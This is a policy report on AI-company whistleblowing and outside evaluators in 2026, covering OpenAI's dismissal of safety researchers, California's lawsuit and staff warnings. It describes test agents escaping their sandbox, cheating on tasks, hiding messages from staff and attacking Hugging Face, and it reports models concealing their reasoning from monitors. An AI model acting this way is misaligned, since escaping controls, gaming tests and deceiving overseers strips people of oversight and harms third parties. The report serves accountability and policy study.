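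If federal duties replaced those in SB 53, California employees could still report breaches of the federal duties, because section 1102.5 covers federal as well as state law. But SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so safety staff could lose their protection for reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, unless Congress preserved or replaced that protection.

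## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

Neither California's law nor the proposed federal one would protect an employee who takes a concern to a private organisation. That gap mattered in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on the safety of its models. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information. They believe the company punished them for their safety work, which for two of them included investigating a cyberattack by OpenAI's own models.

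### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into computer systems. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, with reduced safeguards and in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got round the controls and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* describes about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Many had concluded that their test problems were impossible and were looking for ways to cheat. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

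OpenAI says it learned of the attack from the victim, Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent of unknown origin had broken into its systems, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the discovery from a talk OpenAI gave in August. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel its credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack.

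Earlier signs had appeared in May, when, according to Shivam, agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal software store and used a flaw in it to reach the internet. OpenAI took the compromised store offline and rebuilt it in early July, but on 8 July the agents started hiding messages in its directory names. Some staff apparently knew about the message board, and it is unclear why they did not alert the executives responsible for security.

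If OpenAI's account is right, no employee could have reported the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, because nobody was watching. But an employee could have reported the earlier signs, since somebody had noticed enough to rebuild the software store. A report that reached the right executive in June might have led OpenAI to stop the tests.

A person who read one of those 70,000 messages or files every minute would need about 1,167 hours, or 29 working weeks, to finish them. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to go through the records. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), they wrote that a manual analysis would have been "completely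 infeasible" in the time they had, and that they might not have noticed if the model had lied to them.

### Warnings about unreadable reasoning

Many leading models write out intermediate steps, known as a "chain of thought", before they answer. Staff can read these notes to see what a model is planning, and OpenAI's researchers used them to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The notes would become less useful if developers adopted designs that do more reasoning inside the network and less in words.

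The fullest account of what the three researchers did about this is the Hindustan Times article *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries Wall Street Journal reporting. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper, co-authored by Wang, arguing that developers should preserve readable reasoning. In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel with about two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive.

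These internal reports described a danger that no US law appears to forbid, a model whose reasoning people cannot read. The danger was not remote. In a letter published on 9 September, Senator Blumenthal noted that OpenAI had acknowledged its new model, Astra, would be harder to monitor and more likely to try to evade monitoring (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). He asked why the company had deployed it anyway, weeks after the attack.

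### The leak investigation

OpenAI let METR examine the agents' attack on Hugging Face but restricted the inquiry to the week of the attack, with a few days on site, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak, whom OpenAI had named to the team working with METR, says he complained internally that METR would get too little access.

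METR hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records, and Korbak wrote to him on both OpenAI's internal Slack and Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni says he also sent Greenblatt his proposal, with company secrets removed, after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it.

On 1 September, six days after METR published its report, The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Within weeks OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats to delete automatically. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies being the source of any confidential information in the story. About a week after the phone checks, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings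 and dismissed them. The dismissals became public at the start of October.

The table gives the reasons as the researchers described them to the Wall Street Journal and in posts quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had dealt with METR through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job |
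| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | She had repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

OpenAI told the Journal it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it had no problem with Wang's access to the mailbox in itself, so it is unclear what it objected to in her case. Wang says she did not share the message with anyone. According to KJZZ, OpenAI says all three broke its policies more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

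### The letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring outside auditors into the company, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and let its safety researchers talk openly with those elsewhere. They also wanted clear rules on working with outside organisations, so that staff would know the limits. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*, Balesni wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had dismissed them "for prioritizing safety" over its near-term interests.

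The next day, OpenAI's research leaders responded that an investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces the statement in full. OpenAI praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas, agreed that the industry should keep its models monitorable, and promised to announce agreements with outside assessors within weeks.

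### What each side has shown

Both sides agree that Korbak and Balesni had been in contact with people outside the company, partly on Signal. The two sides disagree about whether any secret left OpenAI and why the company acted.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or what damage followed. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The researchers have offered no evidence linking the dismissals to their warnings beyond the timing and the subject. They say OpenAI gave them no written explanation, so they have no document to publish. Neither side can use the deleted messages to show whether there was a leak.

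The dispute is hard to settle partly because the three researchers were worried about designs that hide a model's reasoning, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Warning about such a design in useful detail comes close to disclosing it. OpenAI could therefore have been sincerely looking for a leak and still have been most likely to suspect the people who had complained most.

OpenAI's silence is little evidence of who is right, because a careful employer would keep quiet to protect its secrets and its former staff's privacy, and so would one with a weak case. The company may also have learned to keep quiet from its dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him explicitly what he had done wrong, and that the explanation made the company look worse.

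None of the three appears to have brought a legal claim. A lawsuit would be the most likely way for outsiders to learn more, since OpenAI would probably have to hand over the records of its investigation.

### Whether talking to an evaluator is whistleblowing

Congressman Greg Casar said that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said in a post, which Nolan quotes, that he knew of no law protecting disclosure to an outside safety organisation, and that there probably should not be one.

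METR cannot give a developer orders, but it can publish its findings and press the company to act. An employee who told METR about a danger that the company was hiding would therefore be a whistleblower in the ordinary sense. None of the three researchers says they did this. Korbak says he was doing his job, and Balesni says he shared a policy proposal with the secrets removed. The clearest whistleblowing by any of them took place inside OpenAI, when Balesni took his proposal to a board member and a senior executive.

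A legal claim would probably have to rest on those internal warnings. The three researchers may well be "covered employees" under California's SB 53, but a proposal about where the whole industry's designs are heading might be too general to count as a report of a catastrophic risk.

Bans on retaliation can also cover people whom an employer only perceives as whistleblowers, according to *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*. That could matter to people who deny disclosing anything, but probably only if the employer suspected them of a disclosure the law protects, such as one to a regulator. OpenAI, however, apparently suspected the researchers of talking to Greenblatt.

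The argument for extending the law to evaluators is that they have technical knowledge that a state attorney general's office may lack. The main objection is that any private group could call itself a safety organisation. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, companies fear that even the staff of evaluators they invite could take proprietary information to rivals.

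A narrower law could protect only disclosures about the subjects of an evaluation, made to an evaluator the company has given access. It would have covered Korbak if he was answering METR's questions about the attack. It would be harder to apply to messages sent to Greenblatt, who was at different times an outside campaigner for readable reasoning and a METR contractor with access to OpenAI's records. Whether a message was protected might depend on which role he was in when he read it.

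### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI had already let outside researchers work on its premises. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They worked under escort, on devices that never left the building, and found several weaknesses. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not reveal what it had removed.

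On 12 September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic, which had already made a similar promise, announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. It draws on CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* and *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

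| Terms | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Internal tools and systems broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Models, data and records needed to check four agreed claims |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information, as with colleagues | Only employees whom OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest names |
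| Publication | No prior approval | Two reports, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Redactions | Narrow categories; METR can describe them and object in public | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |

METR has a much smaller role at OpenAI than at Anthropic. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Transluce has six weeks to review tests of model behaviour and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

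Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### Whether evaluators can replace or protect insider reports

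Unlike employees, evaluators can publish under their own names without risking dismissal, and METR's report gave the public far more information about the week of the attack than OpenAI had. But evaluators investigate only what their agreement covers. METR could examine only one week of July, so its inquiry did not include the notes that agents left in May. An employee who knew about those notes could have told METR that the week was too short.

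Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She also criticises OpenAI for not giving any of the four access to its internal Slack, where they could have seen what staff were discussing.

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI wants to tell Apollo that a manager switched off a monitor during a training run. If the engineer is not on the approved list, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so the company would probably learn who had come forward. If the engineer is on the list, Apollo can publish the claim only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This rule keeps rumours out of the report, and a refusal might embarrass the company, but the rule does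 little for an engineer who wants to stay anonymous.

The approved list also reduces the chance that a warning reaches the evaluator. If three people know of a fault and OpenAI has approved a random tenth of its employees, there is about a 27% chance that at least one of the three is on the list (1 − 0.9^3). In practice OpenAI would presumably approve the people closest to the work under review, which should improve the odds, but it would also be deciding who could speak to the evaluator.

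Anthropic's arrangement is better for insiders, since employees can approach METR without asking permission. But Anthropic tells staff not to share some categories of information with METR, including model architectures, because of the risk of leaks. An Anthropic researcher who worried, as Balesni did, that a new design would make a model's reasoning unreadable might be unable to describe the design to the evaluator best placed to judge it. A company's encouragement to talk also doesn't give an employee a legal defence against dismissal.

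### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, the same day the company announced its four evaluators. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. It argues that this broke the law on unfair business practices and created a public nuisance. According to the complaint, in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and it later admitted to the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

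The court has yet to test these allegations. Before the suit, OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" and said it was building more isolated test environments and spending much more on safeguards.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If so, the state knows roughly how many incidents there were but little about most of them, and OpenAI's staff could provide the missing details. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that his office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

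An employee who did so would have much stronger legal protection than someone who wrote to METR. Section 1102.5 covers such reports, whatever the employee's job. The employee could also more easily show a reasonable belief that OpenAI had broken the law when the state's attorney general had already alleged it in court. Employees would still risk informal penalties, but they would not need OpenAI's approval to speak.

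### The effect on other staff

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. The researchers make the same claim in their letter, and Wang wrote that people inside OpenAI were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three. Pamela Mishkin, a former employee, warned OpenAI's staff that the company could dismiss them at any moment.

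All of this comes from the researchers themselves or from people who have left. No current employee has publicly confirmed it, though frightened employees would be unlikely to. OpenAI says critical debates about safety happen there every day and that it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. Korbak's posts give this some support. Shortly before his dismissal, he wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

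The dismissals could spread fear among employees even if OpenAI was entirely justified. Colleagues saw three outspoken safety researchers leave on the same day but did not learn what they had done. An employee who does not know where the limit is will probably stay well short of it, and may avoid legitimate conversations with evaluators as well as forbidden ones. Clear rules of the kind the letter requested would reduce this fear without requiring OpenAI to reveal anything about the three. The approved list for Apollo is a clear rule, but it removes the uncertainty mostly by keeping employees from talking.

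OpenAI could check the claim by comparing how many safety concerns its staff raised, anonymously and by name, in the months before and after the dismissals. It has not published such figures.

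## Public warnings by AI company staff in 2026 and public trust

Between July and December 2026, before and after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, staff at several AI companies raised concerns publicly. Much of what they said was judgement about future risk, which outsiders can weigh but not verify, though some of it was factual and could be checked by an evaluator, a regulator or a careful reader.

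### The petition on pacing AI

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It urged the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By early September, nearly 1,400 people had signed it.

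The petition disclosed no test result or incident, and was newsworthy because of who signed it. Fortune (2026) lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Their support made the petition closer to an industry position than to whistleblowing. It asked for the means to slow down if that ever became necessary, a much smaller request than an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces OpenAI's response, in which the company agreed that the world would need to pace AI if development ever became fast enough and offered to help the government prepare.

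### Jacob Coxon's resignation and testimony

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives".

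His main factual claim was that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that two Anthropic team leaders supported part of this under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads research on making models act as people intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Their replies are good evidence that such fears are common at Anthropic, though not that the fears are correct.

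Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". According to Gizmodo, he acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets. He fits the broad meaning of whistleblower because he warned of a danger he knew through his work, but he reported no specific event for a regulator to investigate.

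Anthropic replied that it had always been open about AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks" and that it builds models with some of the industry's strongest safeguards, according to CNN's report in KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'*. Hubinger added that the company's risk report rates current models as unlikely to gain dangerous power. Coxon was worried about later models, so this assessment does not contradict that concern.

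On 5 October Coxon testified to the New York City Council that on the current path humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked the company representatives to quantify the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer did not know the figure and said that 1%, 10% and 20% would all be unacceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Dwyer's standard is reasonable, but the council did not learn how OpenAI decides whether a model meets it.

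### David Robinson's essay

In October, David Robinson, OpenAI's former safety transparency lead, published an essay in The Atlantic explaining why he had quit. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches.

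Robinson objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. He wanted the kind of redundancy used in nuclear power and aviation, where no single fault should cause a disaster. Two independent safeguards that each fail once in 100 attempts will both fail about once in 10,000, but the second adds much less protection if a single fault can disable both.

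Investigators can examine the events Robinson gave as examples. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* mentions the attack on Hugging Face and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. Testing Robinson's wider claim, that such incidents are typical of the industry, would require a count of them at each company. California's lawsuit provides an alleged count, but only for OpenAI.

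OpenAI responded that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. There is some evidence for this. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August the company slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold in its safety framework. It released Astra the following month. Robinson considered staying to press for change from inside, but thought the company moved too fast for that to work.

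### The Axios report on unreleased models

The most specific claims came on 24 November in an Axios report based on more than two dozen unnamed sources. They said that some of the companies' internal models had concealed how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. They also said that the systems had been difficult or impossible to control in some tests. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* adds that some insiders wanted to stop training new models. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* reports that some staff thought executives were out of touch with the risks and would put profit first.

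Test records could show whether a model concealed its reasoning. The Axios report, as relayed by other outlets, identified no model or test, so readers could not check for themselves. METR has inside access at Anthropic and could in principle find and publish the answer there. At OpenAI, Transluce could not publish the answer for a model used only internally.

California's SB 53 may not have required the companies to report what Axios' sources described, because it happened during tests. But the law would have protected safety staff in California who took the same information to the attorney general, if they had reasonable cause to see a catastrophic risk. They lack that protection when they talk to a journalist.

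OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. In these statements, neither company confirmed or denied that models had misled their testers.

### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh, who had led Anthropic's internal research infrastructure team, published a 4,000-word letter to his former colleagues on 1 December. He argued that Anthropic sees staying ahead as a moral duty because it believes that it alone will take the right precautions, and that this makes compromises on safety easier to justify (Faisal, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*).

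As evidence, Zarkesh cites the February 2026 revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which he says removed commitments to pause development under certain conditions. The Future of Life Institute had already made a similar criticism. Anyone can check the claim by comparing the published versions, but the text doesn't show why Anthropic made the change. Zarkesh blames competition, while Anthropic argued in June that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up (Olson, *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*).

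Zarkesh also credited Anthropic for bringing in outside evaluators and delaying its next large training runs. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports that he called his earlier attitude to Sam Altman "far too cynical" and wants the heads of the two companies to talk directly. Anthropic declined to comment.

### What followed the warnings

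| Event in 2026 | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|
| September: Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk say AI development needs to slow | Came days after Coxon's post, but OpenAI's leaders had voiced similar concerns before it |
| Late September: companies agree voluntary safety steps with President Trump | Sequence in time only |
| 5 October: New York City Council hearing | Menin asked Coxon to testify |
| 24 November: members of Congress call for action | They were reacting to the Axios report |
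| November: House members launch an AI safety caucus; Democrats promise oversight of how companies disclose incidents | No stated link |

OpenAI's leaders had raised similar concerns before Coxon's post, although the executives' calls for a slowdown came so soon after it that they are the easiest response to credit to him. Altman had discussed the need to slow down in July, the day after the petition appeared, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that AI's abilities were advancing faster than researchers' means of controlling it. OpenAI also decided to slow the release of Astra about three weeks before the post, so Coxon cannot have caused that decision. He may have made it easier for executives to repeat in public what they already thought.

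Coxon's influence is clearer at the New York hearing, though Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had risked his OpenAI equity to remain free to speak, also testified. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. SpaceX's AI unit did not comply, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce a subpoena against it.

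One of the bills before the council would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay for violations. Coxon would not have received any money under it, because he reported no violation.

After the Axios report, Congressman Greg Casar said that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to delay action until the following year. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November, so the investigations they promised could begin in January 2027 with subpoena power.

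Congress may also override fewer state protections than the first version of the FRONTIER Act would have. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only state AI laws that are less strict. Safety staff in California might then keep their protection for reporting catastrophic risks, depending on how the final text defines strictness. Nothing published connects her change to the staff warnings.

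### Attention, concern and trust

Attention is the easiest effect to measure. Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within days, though that figure does not measure how many people believed him. *AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), describes a surge of public interest in AI risk that the chief executives' statements then increased.

An NBC exit poll at the November elections, cited by Lau and colleagues, found that AI and data centres were a major factor in the choice of candidate for more than half of voters. The question covers two subjects, so someone angry about a data centre near their home could have answered yes without having heard of Coxon. It also measures how much people care about AI, which can be the same whether or not they trust the companies.

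To find out whether a warning changes trust, researchers could show it to a random half of a sample and ask everyone the same questions. They would need to ask separately about honesty and competence. Someone who reads Hubinger's post might think Anthropic is more honest about the danger but less able to control it, and a single question about trust could then show no change.

### The argument that open reporting earns trust

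If staff can speak safely, the public has a reason beyond a company's own publicity to believe it, because people who know the facts are free to contradict it. Their support also counts for more when they are free to criticize. Coxon's statement that he had seen no compromise on safety is stronger evidence for Anthropic than a press release would be, because he had just accused the company of irresponsibility.

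On this view, the aim is for the public's trust in a company to be well founded, even if that means less trust. A sound warning about a careless company should lower that trust.

The argument holds only if the public looks beyond the number of complaints. A company whose staff speak freely will probably appear in more alarming headlines than one whose staff are afraid to. If customers and legislators judged by the headlines, they would reward the company whose staff are afraid. Anthropic's open disagreements in September could have had this effect, because Hubinger and Marks still worked there when they posted.

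### The argument that alarms wear trust out or sell products

An AI reporter at Fortune (2026) described Coxon's post as another doomsday message that leaves the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that others had said similar things before Coxon. In February, the Anthropic researcher Mrinank Sharma had resigned, warning that the world was "in peril". Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, found his resignation letter "painfully devoid of specifics" and observed that such resignations often advertise the person leaving.

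Warnings about extinction can also draw attention away from harms that are easier to demonstrate. EPIC, a privacy group, used the New York hearing to press for action on AI harms already affecting the city's residents. Olson would likewise give more weight to cybersecurity, privacy and human agency than to extinction, whose probability and path are uncertain. Evidence of bias or of harm to children can support a specific remedy, such as changing a model or its age check.

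One objection to these warnings is that they are promotional, because talk of superhuman danger makes a product sound powerful and invites rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused an Anthropic co-founder of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". OpenAI and Anthropic published warnings about AI in the same fortnight that they released their most powerful models and filed to go public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*.

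The timing shows that the companies were willing to warn and sell at the same time, but it does not show that the staff were insincere. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested, so it is unlikely that he was trying to raise its value. He still had a financial interest in the industry through his equity in OpenAI. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged from long experience of corporate claims that Amodei and his colleagues were not faking their concern.

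Even a sincere warning can work as advertising, because investors may hear "dangerously capable" as "capable". This objection is weaker against accusations of bad practice, such as Robinson's account of OpenAI's culture or the Axios sources' fear that executives would put profit first. Yahoo Finance reported that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price before trading opened on the day the Axios report appeared. Other news could explain the fall, but it does not suggest that the warnings worked as advertising.

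### Unnamed sources and untestable warnings

Axios kept its sources' identities confidential, but its reporters presumably knew who they were and could ask what each had seen. Readers had to trust the reporters on this and could not tell how many of the sources had witnessed a test themselves.

Whether insiders saw separate evidence matters more than how many of them make a claim. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, and any one insider is three times as likely to make it if it is true as if it is false. Three insiders who each saw separate evidence raise the chance to 75%. If all three are repeating what they heard about the same test, the chance is 25%, the same as with one insider.

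Hearing from the employees directly, as Casar wants, would help with this because legislators could question each witness. But it would also expose people who had good reason to stay anonymous, especially weeks after OpenAI's dismissals. A closed session would protect them better, though the public would then have to rely on the legislators' account.

Naming the speaker does not make a forecast testable. Critics call warnings of extinction unscientific because nobody can verify or disprove them, according to Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’*. Suppose one expert puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% and another at 0.1%, and a reader finds them equally credible. If humanity survives the decade, the reader should favour the second expert by only about 53% to 47%, because both experts expected survival.

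The public can learn only so much from numerical forecasts of extinction, but that is no reason to ignore the danger, since waiting for proof would be absurd. Staff can make their warnings more useful by adding claims that others can test sooner, such as how often a model misleads its monitors or which safeguards failed in a particular incident. Confidentiality agreements may explain why many leave out such details, as was probably the case for the signatories of the 2024 open letter.

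The press can also misreport the few details a warning contains. Hubinger put his personal estimate above 10%. CNN reported it as under 10%, and the Financial Express attributed the figure to Anthropic as a company.

Someone who has already resigned publicly could give the details of their concerns to California's attorney general or the EU's AI Office and tell the public only that they had done so. Journalists could then ask the authority what it had done about the report, without anyone publishing a secret.
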